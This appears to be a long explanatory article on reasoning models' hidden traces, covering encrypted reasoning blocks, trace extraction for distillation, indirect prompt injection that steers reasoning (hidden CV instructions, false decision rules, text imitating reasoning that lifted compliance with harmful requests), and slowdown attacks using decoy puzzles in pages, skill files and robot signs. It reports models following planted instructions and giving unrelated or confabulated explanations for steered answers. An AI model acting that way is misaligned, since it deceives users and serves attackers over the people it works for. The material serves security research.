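# Steering and extracting the hidden reasoning of AI models

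## What is hidden reasoning, and why do providers keep it private?

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Given a hard question, it restates the problem, tries an approach, checks the result and sometimes switches to another approach, all in more or less ordinary text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell many of the most capable reasoning models, do not show customers these steps in full. Some attackers plant text in a document to change how the model reasons, and others recover the reasoning that the company meant to keep private.

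Language models work in tokens, units of text about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. Reasoning tokens are the ones a model generates as intermediate steps before its visible answer, and their full text for one request is called a reasoning trace (much of the literature says "chain of thought"). OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says a request can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. They can easily outnumber the tokens in the answer. In an example in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens were reasoning, and in OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, 128 of 148 were reasoning when the request was for a joke. Customers pay for reasoning tokens at the output rate. These tokens also take up room in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once, so a request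 can run out of room during the reasoning, and the customer is then charged without receiving an answer.

Customers get more accurate answers for the money. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the company's first reasoning model, o1, reports that o1 solved on average 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of o1's extra training, but OpenAI also found that o1 became more accurate the longer it reasoned.

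### One sequence of tokens

A language model generates each token from all the tokens before it. The software that runs the model joins all its input into a single sequence, including the developer's instructions, the user's question, attached documents and pages fetched by a search tool. Markers show where each part begins and what role it has. The model then adds its reasoning to the end of this sequence, followed by its answer.

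OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run, show this arrangement openly. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes reasoning, tool calls and the final answer as labelled channels within one series of messages. Whoever runs the model applies rules about what to keep in that series. They remove the reasoning once the model has given a final answer, but keep it if the model has stopped to call a tool, because the model has not finished. Commercial systems treat tool calls similarly. Anthropic's *Thinking*, its documentation on reasoning in Claude models, says that tool results take the position of user messages but belong to "one continuous reasoning flow".

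Both attacks are possible because the markers are a convention the model learns in training and do not isolate one part of the sequence from another. A sentence in an attached document can affect the reasoning that comes after it, as it must for the model to be useful for reading documents. The model can also, in principle, copy from a reasoning trace in the sequence, as it can from any other text there.

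### One request, followed through

Google's *Thought Signatures*, a documentation page for the Gemini models, gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to check a flight and, if it is delayed, book a taxi for two hours before departure. The user's software sends this to Google through an API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another). The model reasons about the request, then stops and returns a call to look up the flight's status. The software looks it up, finds that the flight is delayed until noon, and sends that result back along with everything that came before it. The model then returns a call to book a taxi for 10 a.m. The software books it and sends a third request, and the model replies with the written answer.

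In an exchange like this one, the model keeps nothing between requests. The second request must include the model's reasoning from before the look-up, or the model has to start again from the visible text. So the provider encrypts the reasoning trace and sends it to the software with the tool call, as an encrypted reasoning block. The software cannot read the block and is supposed to return it unchanged. The provider then decrypts it and puts the reasoning back in its place in the sequence. With Gemini 3 models, leaving out the block during tool use causes an error. By the third request in the taxi example, the software has two blocks to return.

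Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems work in much the same way, and both can also provide a reasoning summary, a shortened version of the trace that the customer can read. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. The company's server rebuilds the reasoning from the encrypted copy, so if the customer has chosen to leave the summary out, any text a developer types into the empty space has no effect. Customers pay for the full trace whether or not they see a summary, and on Anthropic's newer models, as on OpenAI's, they now have to ask for one. A person chatting with an assistant will therefore see the answer and perhaps a summary. The encrypted copy stays in the software's records of the conversation, where few people have any reason to look at it.

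Returning the reasoning seems to help modestly. OpenAI reported an improvement of about 3% on SWE-bench, a test in which models repair faults in real software, but did not specify whether it meant percentage points. Providers have since come to rely more on returned reasoning. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 ignored reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation by default. Starting with GPT-5.6, they put it back into the sequence by default where it is available, as do Anthropic's recent models. A block of reasoning can therefore affect a conversation long after the answer it first led to.

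### Why the customer holds the block

The provider could keep the trace and give the customer a reference number, which would be simpler and would better protect the secret. OpenAI offers this to customers who let it store their conversations, but others cannot accept it. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it will not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. A reasoning trace often repeats the customer's material, so storing it would undermine that promise. With an encrypted reasoning block, OpenAI can decrypt the trace in memory, use it for the next response and discard it without writing anything to disk.

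In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) note that customer-held blocks also save the provider the overhead of storing reasoning for every conversation. They infer that, because the block travels with the conversation, a customer can change models partway through, or the provider can reroute a request, without losing the reasoning done so far. This depends on more than one model being able to use the same block.

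### What the encryption guarantees

The blocks appear to use authenticated encryption, a standard technique that hides content and detects tampering. The provider scrambles the trace with a key that only it holds, then computes a short check value, the authentication tag, from the scrambled text and the key. When a block comes back, the provider repeats the calculation. If anyone has changed even one character of the protected part, the tags will not match and the provider rejects the block. Without the key, a customer therefore cannot read the reasoning, edit it undetected, or forge a new block.

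A valid tag shows that a holder of the key made exactly this block, but not that the block belongs to the account, conversation or model it is now being used with. To check that, the provider has to authenticate the context too. Standard schemes allow this through associated data, which is information that stays outside the scrambled text but is used to calculate the tag. If the associated data consists of the customer's account number and a digital fingerprint of the conversation so far, an unaltered block fails the check in a different account or after a different conversation, because the provider recalculates the tag from different information. If the associated data consists of only a version number and the name of the key, an unaltered block passes wherever the provider uses that key.

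Tying a block to its user, conversation or model in this way is called context binding. It is meant to prevent replay, which is returning a block somewhere other than where it came from.

According to Panfilov and colleagues, no provider had published a detailed description of its cryptography by July 2026, so outsiders had to study it by experiment. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green reports on a weekend of tests, in which the blocks grew and shrank with the amount of reasoning and any tampering with the encrypted part caused an error message. He also found that OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted unaltered blocks replayed from other conversations and even other accounts.

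### The reasons for secrecy

OpenAI explained why it hides reasoning when it announced o1 in September 2024. A readable trace might let the company catch a model that was, for instance, trying to manipulate a user, but only if the model writes its reasoning freely. OpenAI therefore decided not to train the reasoning to comply with its content policies. Without that training, the reasoning may contain things the company would not want to publish, so OpenAI did not want to show it to users. It also cited competitive advantage and, without elaborating, user experience.

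Monitoring requires that the provider can read the trace and leaves it alone in training, but not that the trace is hidden from customers. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* links monitoring to secrecy through the company's incentives. A company that published its models' reasoning would be tempted to clean it up, which could teach the model to leave its bad thoughts out of the trace. This seems a fair worry, though it is more about the company's self-restraint than any danger from readers.

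Another reason is competitive advantage, which the developer Simon Willison interpreted at the time as a wish to stop others from training models on reasoning that OpenAI had invested in. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, he was unhappy with the decision, and people still dispute whether providers should hide reasoning. Developers had more reason to complain in 2024, because ChatGPT users at least received a summary, while those who used o1 through the API paid for every reasoning token but saw none of the reasoning.

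Anthropic, by contrast, initially showed the full reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned all of it, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which also offers Claude. With the Claude 4 models, Anthropic switched to returning a summary and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* says that summaries keep the benefits of reasoning "while preventing misuse", but doesn't specify what misuse. The first few lines of a summary were still nearly as detailed as the original. Anthropic has since stopped this in at least one later model, Claude Mythos Preview, whose reasoning is summarized from the first token.

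OpenAI had been vague about competition in 2024 but was more explicit two years later. As late as June 2026, customers had to request its encrypted reasoning blocks. By November, OpenAI sent them by default whenever it was not storing the conversation, but with new conditions. It now drops a returned block if, for example, the customer has switched to another organisation or to a less capable model, and it describes these removals as "one of our safeguards against distillation".

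Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs or reasoning of another, the teacher. It works on answers alone, but a reasoning trace also shows how the teacher broke the problem down and what it deduced along the way, and ordinary training can teach the student to imitate those steps. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (Lu, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) cites reports by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI of attempts to copy their models this way, including attempts to coerce a model into revealing its traces. All three companies have a commercial interest in secrecy, so independent figures would be useful, though there is little reason to doubt that rivals would like the data.

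Providers also keep traces private because they may contain dangerous or sensitive information. Panfilov and colleagues point out that developers train models to keep dangerous information out of their answers but not necessarily out of their reasoning, for much the same reason OpenAI gave in 2024. A model can work through a harmful topic and then give a harmless reply. Traces may also repeat passwords or personal details from files the model has processed. Anthropic sometimes returns part of the reasoning only in encrypted form, instead of as a readable summary, when its safety systems have flagged that part.

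### Two kinds of attacker

Extraction is the recovery of hidden reasoning in readable form. The obvious attacker is a customer, and the victim is the provider. The customer has an ordinary account and can send requests to the model and see its responses, but has no access to the provider's servers or to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The aim may be distillation, or harmful detail that the model left out of its answer. In the distillation case, as Lu and colleagues define it, the attacker already has a set of questions with their final answers and wants enough of the target model's reasoning on them to train a student model.

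Another attacker targets other users through their documents or logs. One method uses planted text, which the attacker puts in a document, web page or tool result to influence a model that processes it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It is steering when the planted text changes the content, direction or length of the model's reasoning. The attacker may never interact with the model directly, since the victim's own assistant fetches the text. A second method is to collect conversation logs that developers have published with the encrypted reasoning blocks still inside. The logs already contain the reasoning, so the attacker doesn't need to query the model that produced it. As Panfilov and colleagues observe, a provider watching that model for suspicious requests may therefore see nothing.

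The distinction matters for defence. Providers can close the accounts of customers who keep asking for reasoning, but this doesn't protect the model from text planted on a web page. Filtering out planted text also doesn't stop a customer who wants the model's trace for training.

Secrecy makes it harder to see when someone has steered a model's reasoning. If a planted sentence causes an assistant to misbehave, the user has at best a summary of the reasoning in which to look for where it happened. Researchers who want to measure how planted text affects a commercial model's reasoning need the trace or a substitute, such as the token count on the bill, so much of the careful work uses open-weight models, whose traces anyone running them can record. Lu and colleagues limited their trace-level tests to such models, also citing the commercial providers' terms of use. Steering and extraction, which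 means reading the hidden reasoning, can also involve the same encrypted reasoning block. If a model has absorbed a malicious instruction into its reasoning, another user who resumes the conversation may send that instruction back to the provider without being able to read it.

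## How can text in a document redirect a model's reasoning?

The wording of a sentence in a document can lead a model to treat it as an instruction to follow, a fact or standard to judge by, or something the model has already worked out. This can happen even when markers separate the document from the user's request.

Suppose a shopper asks an assistant whether a steel kettle or a glass one will last longer, and the assistant reads customer reviews to find out. Several reviewers have used the steel kettle for three years without trouble, while several others report that the glass one began to leak within months. A fair comparison favours steel, but the company selling the glass kettle wants the assistant to recommend glass, and it can post a review too. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) lists product reviews among the legitimate channels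 through which an attacker can reach a chatbot's document collection. One planted document can affect every user whose question leads the system to retrieve it, and a defence that checks only what the user typed will miss it.

### Inside the model

Choosing the best of several documents is a simpler version of the shopper's problem. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, traced how a planted sentence changes that choice. They gave open-weight models a query and four web documents and asked which document answered it best. They then inserted an instruction into one document urging the model to favour it, changed nothing else, and studied the cases in which the model switched its answer. They also gave the models factual questions with a persuasive passage arguing for a wrong answer. In both tasks the models had to reply with a single letter from A to D.

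A language model contains many attention heads, small components that weigh the tokens in the input and copy information mainly from those with the most weight. To find which heads mattered, the researchers reran each model on the altered input while restoring one component at a time to its values from the clean input. Most components made almost no difference, but in each of four model families, one or a few heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the effect. These heads mainly copied whichever option they attended to. In Llama 3, on the factual questions, restoring only how the most important head weighed the tokens raised the probability of the correct answer by 42 percentage points on average. Restoring the head's entire output raised it by 47.

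Earlier heads detected keywords in the persuasive passage and changed a signal attached to each option, which determined how much attention the option received. When the researchers raised this signal for a chosen option, the models picked that option more often, while changes in random directions had negligible effects. The planted text changed what a few components attended to without damaging the model's knowledge.

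These results come from models that answered with one letter and wrote no reasoning. Sun and colleagues leave open whether the same heads matter when a model writes freely. But a planted sentence can evidently change a model's choice even when there is no written reasoning to steer.

The markers should limit this by indicating how much authority each piece of text has. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well models keep track of these markers. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for five roles: system instructions, user messages, the model's reasoning, its answers and tool results. They trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from the values the model computes internally. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only how the markers changed those values.

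The researchers applied the classifier to a short conversation about gardening with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. On average, it rated the model's real reasoning 85% likely to be reasoning. The average was 83% with all the markers removed and 85% with the whole conversation marked as user text. In a larger test on four open-weight models, the researchers relabelled users' messages from 200 real conversations as tool results, and the classifiers still rated them 76% to 88% likely to be user text. Inside these models, wording evidently mattered much more than the official label.

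### An instruction that joins the task

The seller of the glass kettle could post a review telling any assistant that compares the two kettles to recommend the glass one and play down its leaks. If the model takes this as part of the shopper's request, it stops working out which kettle lasts longer and starts looking for the best case for the glass one. It may still use the honest reviews, but it will use them selectively.

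Wirth (2026), in *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, recorded how an instruction hidden in a CV changed a model's reasoning trace. Wirth gave the open-weight model Qwen3 30B a job description for a data scientist and three invented CVs. The weakest belonged to Jonas Becker, a supermarket cashier with a business degree. Without the instruction, the model chose the best-qualified candidate, and its reasoning described Becker as "clearly unqualified". Wirth then added white text to Becker's CV, instructing the model to select Becker and portray the others negatively. The new trace included the line "We must reframe Jonas as the best fit" and used the job's location in Mannheim to argue that Becker, as a native German speaker, would fit in best.

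Wirth also tested a version of Qwen3 30B that doesn't write out reasoning. It followed the instruction too, but claimed Becker had worked with Python, which a recruiter could easily check against his CV. The reasoning model's argument would have been harder to catch because it was based on something true.

Wirth then planted more elaborate instructions, some deliberately absurd, such as one to present a mediocre grade as a strength. The reasoning model followed even this one, while the other version ignored it. But the reasoning model's recommendation also described Becker's basic database skills as "reframed as" something more impressive, which would have alerted a careful reader.

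The clean run leaves little doubt that the hidden text changed the reasoning. But Wirth presents this as a qualitative case study, so it doesn't measure how often this would happen. The two versions of Qwen3 also differ in their training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

Many models now resist open commands of this sort. Ye and colleagues asked agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) to summarise a web page containing a fake user command to upload a file of secrets. Most models complied in 0% to 2% of attempts, although gpt-oss-20b complied in 26%. In another experiment, the researchers tested the same command with 212 different versions of the surrounding text. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent complied 2% of the time when its internal values for the command looked least like those for user text, and 70% of the time when they looked most like them. Some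 of the most effective versions just claimed that the text came from the user.

### A false standard of judgement

A subtler review would contain no instructions to assistants. The seller could write that warranty length is the best guide to how long a kettle will last, and that the glass kettle has the longer warranty. The assistant would still be trying to tell the shopper which kettle would work in three years, but it would be comparing warranties to do so.

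Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Reasoning Hijacking*, tested this approach on models that sort text into categories. They define the attack as planted text that changes the result without changing the user's task or directly commanding a result. They used a second model to collect the reasons models tend to give for choosing a category, such as the signs that an email is spam. For each target email, they picked signs it lacked, then added text to the email presenting those signs as the rules for deciding. For example, if a model accepts that only emails with links count as spam, a spam email without links will get through.

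The researchers tried this on five open-weight models with real emails, online comments and film reviews. They counted only the items that a model had classified correctly before they added the planted text. The text reversed 94% to 96% of those judgements with Google's Gemma 3 27B, depending on the task, and 78% to 93% with the much smaller Qwen3 4B. An attacker wouldn't need the victim's data, since rules drawn from emails invented by a model worked just as well against Gemma.

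To check whether the models were still doing the user's task, the researchers added harmless requirements to the developer's instructions, such as returning the result in a particular format. Gemma met three of the four requirements 98% of the time despite the false rules. It often missed the fourth even without an attack, and met it slightly more often with the false rules present. When the planted text contained an open command instead, Gemma met each requirement less than half the time.

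Ordinary-looking text is harder to filter because a filter can look for commands, or for signs that the model has abandoned its task, and a false standard provides neither. Reviews are full of advice about what to look for in a kettle, and a shopper would want the assistant to use it. To reject the advice about warranties, a filter would need information about what makes kettles last.

The results with Gemma fit this explanation. On toxic comments, a protective instruction in the developer's prompt cut the success rate of one open command from 99% to 5%, but false rules still succeeded 94% of the time. Some open commands survived such defences. A longer attack that led gradually from the document's subject to the command succeeded every time with Qwen3 4B. Tone alone may also influence a model. In *Reasoning-Style Poisoning of LLM Agents via Stealthy Style Transfer*, Zhou and Wang (2025)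 rewrote documents in an overcautious or hasty tone while keeping the facts the same. They report that agents either took many more steps or made premature errors, and that the documents got past content filters.

Liu and colleagues probably overstate what a false standard can do alone. Their planted text also checked the item against the false rules step by step and ended by stating the wrong category. Without this worked argument, the success rate on undefended models fell to between 35% and 62%, which seems a better estimate of the false standard's own effect. In all three tasks, with both Gemma and Qwen3 4B, random rules with the argument worked better than well-chosen rules without it, even though the researchers hadn't checked that the item broke the random rules. The argument seems to have mattered more than the choice of rules, although it also made the text longer and gave the model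 an answer to copy.

Liu and colleagues also found that models were more vulnerable on the tasks they were better at, with a correlation of 0.62 across 15 combinations of model and task. They suggest that models do well on easy tasks by relying on shortcuts, and that an attacker only has to replace one shortcut with another. That's plausible, but they didn't examine any reasoning traces to check whether the models used such shortcuts.

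### Text written like reasoning

The seller could also write a review that reads like a model's own reasoning. In it, the seller would go through the reviews of both kettles, note the leaks, attribute them to one faulty batch and conclude that the glass kettle lasts longer. A model might continue from that conclusion without checking whether there was a faulty batch.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Poisoning Attacks against R1-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, tested whether document text can redirect a model's reasoning in systems that search a document collection and pass the closest matches to the model. They noticed that models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, tend to reason in a recognisable pattern, in which they review the evidence, raise a further consideration and then combine everything. The researchers thought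 a model might mistake a document written in this pattern for its own earlier reasoning.

They chose 100 real search questions and, for each one, had another model write a document in this pattern that argued for a wrong answer. They tested these documents and simpler attacks on two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, one standard and one trained on R1's outputs. The table shows how often each attack produced the attacker's answer.

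| Planted document | Standard model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence stating the wrong answer | 32% | 24% |
| A command to ignore the other documents | 65% | 32% |
| False information in an ordinary passage | 58% | 51% |
| False information written like reasoning | 56% | 61% |

The open command lost half its effect on the reasoning model, while the documents written like reasoning did slightly better. But with only 100 questions, the difference between 56% and 61% could easily be chance. Separating the search from the model's response gives stronger evidence. The search found the documents written like reasoning 89% of the time, compared with 99% for the ordinary false passages. But when the reasoning model received a document written like reasoning, it gave the attacker's answer 69% of the time, compared with 52% for an ordinary false passage.

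People might not notice these documents either. Three annotators read ten successful attacks of each kind and rated the documents written like reasoning 4.5 out of 5 for fluency on average, about the same as ordinary false passages, while the open commands scored 1.2. Larger models resisted all the attacks better, but the researchers didn't test the full R1 model here.

A follow-up, *AdversarialCoT* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), targeted larger reasoning models, including Qwen3 and GLM4.5. An attacking model planted a document, read the target's response, revised the document and tried again, for up to three rounds. With these revisions, success rates on 100 questions from each of three datasets rose from 34–47% to 71–80% against Qwen3, and from 21–39% to 52–71% against GLM4.5. Documents tailored to one model usually worked less well on another. The researchers didn't give the simpler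 attacks the same rounds of revision, so the results are stronger evidence that revising helps than that imitating reasoning does.

The attacking model could also read the target's reasoning after each attempt and see which claims the target had rejected and why. A provider that hides its models' reasoning denies attackers this feedback, so hiding it may offer some protection against steering as well as extraction. The attacker could still learn something from the final answer.

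These documents may work simply because they make a more detailed case. Ye and colleagues tried to separate the effects of a document's style and its argument. They took 313 harmful requests that OpenAI's models normally refuse and added invented reasoning, in the target model's style, that justified answering. They put this text in the user's own message rather than in a planted document. The models complied with at most 4% of the plain requests. With the invented reasoning, the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini complied more than 80% of the time, and three GPT-5 models between 17% and 52%.

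The quality of the argument made little difference. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time, and plausible ones 63%. But when another model rephrased the text to remove the style typical of the target model's reasoning while keeping the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%. The argument's persuasiveness can't explain that drop, unless the rephrasing also removed something else that mattered.

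The classifier results support the same conclusion. The classifier rated the invented reasoning 79% likely to be the model's own, the genuine reasoning 68%, and the rephrased version 29%. Across 626 attempts, the attack succeeded 9% of the time where this rating was lowest and 90% where it was highest. However, half of those attempts used the rephrased text, so the style effect already found may account for much of this trend.

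The researchers also put invented reasoning on a web page with the fake command to upload a file, and the agents complied in 56% to 70% of attempts. This is the clearest sign that text written like reasoning can be dangerous in a document, although the page still contained the command.

A smaller comparison suggests that a model can follow inserted text without mistaking it for its own thoughts. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the same hint in the user's message, the developer's instructions and the reasoning trace. The model treated the hint as the user's wish when it was in the user's message, and referred to it as something in the assistant's reasoning when it was in the developer's instructions. It wrote as though the idea were its own only when the hint was in the trace. This was a case study, and the hints may not have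 imitated the models' style as closely as those of Ye and colleagues.

### How to tell whether the reasoning changed

To show that planted text steered a model's reasoning to a different answer, researchers need to establish that the text changed the reasoning and that the changed reasoning affected the answer. A different answer alone shows neither, because the text could have influenced the answer directly, as it did when models could respond only with a letter.

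Most of the large experiments measured only answers. Liu and colleagues counted changed categories, and both studies by Song and colleagues counted wrong final answers, even though they used open-weight models and could have measured the reasoning too. These experiments show that planted text can reliably change conclusions, but not that it does so by changing the reasoning. Wirth has better evidence that the reasoning changed, but from very few runs.

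Researchers have weaker evidence about closed models. Ye and colleagues could examine the internal values of open-weight models, but for o4-mini and GPT-5 they could only count how often the attack worked. A summary of a model's reasoning may leave out the sentence that mattered, and a token count can show that the model reasoned for longer but not what it reasoned about.

Good evidence shows that a model's reasoning can affect its answer. Hao and colleagues asked three open-weight models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, where one name almost always appears. They then inserted a reason for leaving that name out directly into the reasoning. Across 50 such questions, the expected name appeared in more than 99% of lists before the insertion. Afterward, it appeared in 26% or 44% of DeepSeek-R1's lists, depending on the kind of reason, and in 14% or less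 of the lists from two Qwen3 models. Someone who can only plant text in a document can't write directly into the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that such text can redirect it.

Asking the models what had happened was little help. Their answers acknowledged the influence of the inserted reason only 1% to 18% of the time when it was a hatred of humans, and 14% to 71% of the time when it was milder. The other answers usually gave an unrelated but respectable explanation, such as a preference for a more diverse list.

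The reasoning trace may not explain an answer either. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave eight models documents that contradicted known facts. In one prompt, the user presented the document as a source they had found. In another, the user asked the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. In 71 cases, a model followed the document under one prompt and rejected it under the other. Yet the two reasoning traces were almost as similar as when the answers agreed (0.78 versus 0.82 on a measure of textual similarity). In one case, a document described a Japanese astronomer as a politician. Claude recited the same facts about his comet and his guitar teaching both times, but partly accepted the claim under one prompt and rejected it under the other.

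A measure of overall similarity could miss one decisive sentence, and 71 cases across eight models is a small sample. Jeripity Venkata also compared the text that the reasoning models return separately from their answers, and found that this text differed more when the answers were opposite. Gemini accounted for most of this difference, and Claude showed none. But Google and Anthropic don't show full traces, so both results probably reflect only part of the models' reasoning.

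In other tests, models often didn't mention what influenced them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study by Anthropic in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time. According to Jeripity Venkata, twelve reasoning models in a separate test acknowledged such influences 87.5% of the time in their reasoning but only 28.6% of the time in their answers. So someone who sees only the answer will probably miss more than someone who can read the reasoning, though neither can assume that the model would mention an influence.

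A trace can also contain a coherent but false account of what happened. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers altered a small reasoning model's internal representation of the user's request, without using a document. The user had asked for a haiku about a quark. In its reasoning, the model claimed that the user had then corrected themselves and asked for one about antibiotics. It wrote the antibiotics haiku, even though the researchers had warned it about the true topic.

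A convincing test of the kettle example would use an open-weight model and run the comparison many times, sometimes with the planted review and sometimes with a genuine one of the same length. If the model judged durability by warranties only after reading the planted review, the review must have changed its reasoning. Researchers could then delete the passage about warranties from the trace, let the model continue, and see whether it went back to recommending steel. They would also have to remove the planted review, or the model could pick up the idea again. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes similar earlier experiments, in which researchers cut Claude models' reasoning short, added mistakes or paraphrased it to see how this affected the answer. Wirth, Liu and colleagues, and Song and colleagues don't edit the reasoning in their studies. Outsiders can't do this with hidden reasoning because they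 can neither read nor change it.

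## How can planted text make a model reason for longer?

Planted text can also make a model reason for much longer without changing its answer. Suppose one of the kettle reviews contained a Sudoku puzzle and a request that assistants solve it first. The assistant might work through the puzzle in its hidden reasoning and then tell the shopper, correctly, that the steel kettle will last longer. The shopper would notice a delay at most, but someone would pay for the extra reasoning.

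Researchers call this a slowdown attack or an overthinking attack. The model works on the puzzle because, as with other planted text, it doesn't reliably separate the document from its task. The slowdown ratio is the number of reasoning tokens the model uses with the planted text divided by the number it uses without it. For example, a model that normally uses 500 reasoning tokens on a question but uses 5,000 after reading the planted text has a slowdown ratio of 10. Because models generate tokens one after another, the delay grows roughly in step with the ratio.

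### The OverThink study

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) considers applications, such as search assistants, that read public web pages and use a reasoning model from a paid provider. The attacker can edit a page the application will read and can test ideas on the same model or a similar one, but can't see inside the model or change the user's question. The attacker also wants the answer to stay the same, because a strange answer might lead someone to investigate.

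The researchers first looked for decoys, meaning irrelevant problems that make a model use many reasoning tokens. Problems that are harder for people did not necessarily use more tokens. Three models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on Sudoku puzzles but only 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The best decoys had many small steps that a model could check one by one, giving it many chances to go back and try again. Most of the experiments used Markov decision processes, which involve calculating the long-run value of choices when the outcomes depend partly on chance.

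A general decoy is a problem unrelated to the user's question that can be planted in any page. Models were good at noticing that it was irrelevant, so the researchers had to add instructions to solve it anyway. A tailored decoy has a made-up link to the question, so that solving it seems necessary, but the attacker must know the question in advance. In some experiments, another model rewrote the planted text over several rounds, and the researchers kept the versions that produced the most reasoning without showing up in the answer. On five questions, the best of these raised o1's average reasoning from 751 tokens to 13,555, about 18 times as many.

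In a larger test, the researchers used the general decoy without this refinement on samples of 100 questions. SQuAD questions come with a short Wikipedia passage, while the researchers paired FreshQA questions with much longer Wikipedia articles. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens without and with the decoy. The last three rows come from a 2026 revision of the paper, which rounds to the nearest ten.

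| Model | SQuAD | Ratio | FreshQA | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 162 → 7,435 | 46 | 565 → 7,146 | 13 |
| o1-mini | 392 → 3,306 | 8 | 456 → 3,136 | 7 |
| o3-mini | 139 → 4,902 | 35 | 559 → 2,182 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 222 → 4,452 | 20 | 546 → 3,187 | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 150 → 2,940 | 20 | 560 → 3,610 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 160 → 6,120 | 39 | 450 → 5,820 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 | 140 → 2,870 | 20 | 340 → 1,710 | 5 |

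The decoy barely changed the models' accuracy. o1 answered every SQuAD question correctly with and without it, and its accuracy on FreshQA rose from 91% to 95%. The largest drop in accuracy among the four models in the original study was four percentage points.

The ratio of 46 is so high largely because o1 normally does little reasoning on SQuAD questions. With the decoy, it used a little over 7,000 reasoning tokens on both SQuAD and FreshQA. The ratio was lower on FreshQA mainly because o1 normally reasoned more about those questions.

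### Newer models and other methods

In the 2026 revision, Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable. On FreshQA, GPT-5 used 3,610 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 2,182 for the older o3-mini. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used about 3,900, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But GPT-5 used fewer tokens than o3-mini on SQuAD, and newer models may reason for longer even when they aren't attacked. GPT-5 is still clearly vulnerable. A tailored decoy, refined over several rounds, raised its reasoning on FreshQA to 15,500 tokens, nearly 28 times the usual amount, while its accuracy stayed at 86%.

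The researchers also tested coding agents by putting decoys in project files. Decoys were most effective in a skill file, which contains instructions an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The slowdown ratio was 2.8 for Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5, 4.3 for Codex running GPT-5.4, and 12.7 for OpenCode running Kimi K2.6. The finished programs passed all their tests. The ratio leaves out some of the extra work, because agents sometimes also wrote programs to solve the decoy. Claude Code's ordinary output rose from about 2,500 tokens to 10,500.

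Contradictions can have the same effect as puzzles. In *CODE*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) planted passages that set a rule about how many of their statements were true, then gave evidence that couldn't fit the rule. They tested five commercial models on 400 questions that required both looking up facts and calculating. Average reasoning length rose by a factor of 5 to 25, and on one dataset GPT-5.1's reasoning went from 447 to 3,376 tokens. Accuracy also rose for every model, probably because the planted passage included the right number among the conflicting ones, which a real attacker couldn't always provide.

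The ratio also depends on the method of averaging. GPT-5.1's ratio on that dataset was 7.6 when the researchers divided one average by the other, but 13.2 when they calculated a ratio for each question and averaged those. The second method is sensitive to questions that normally take very little reasoning, because their ratios can be very large. Reasoning length also varies by chance. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Zou (2026) found that the number of reasoning tokens varied by a factor of up to 9.7 between repeated runs of the same query. Comparing a single run with planted text to a single run without it therefore proves little, but chance is a much less likely explanation for a large difference averaged over 100 or more questions.

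Planted text can make an agent reason for longer even after the step in which it reads the text. In *OTora*, Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) led agents to open a page containing a demanding problem and standing instructions to reason at length. The instructions stayed in the agents' context and kept influencing their later steps. Reasoning increased up to tenfold, while accuracy on the tasks stayed nearly normal. However, the researchers counted the reasoning that agents wrote out visibly between actions, so the figure doesn't cover hidden reasoning.

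For a robot, delay can be more serious than the cost of the extra reasoning. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes signs that an attacker places in view of a robot's camera. Random text had little effect, but signs that combined several demands, such as a calculation and a moral dilemma, slowed one model nearly sevenfold. Help Net Security's *An AI overthinking attack can tie a robot up* (2026) treats this as a best case for the attacker, because that model was closely related to the one the researchers used to design the signs.

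Some attackers don't need planted text because they send the model a demanding prompt themselves. The prompts in *ReasoningBomb* (2026) produced 6 to 7 times as many tokens as ordinary questions. A survey, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), reports a figure of 50 to 100 times for another such attack, ThinkTrap. These figures compare different prompts, so they aren't comparable to ratios for the same question with and without planted text.

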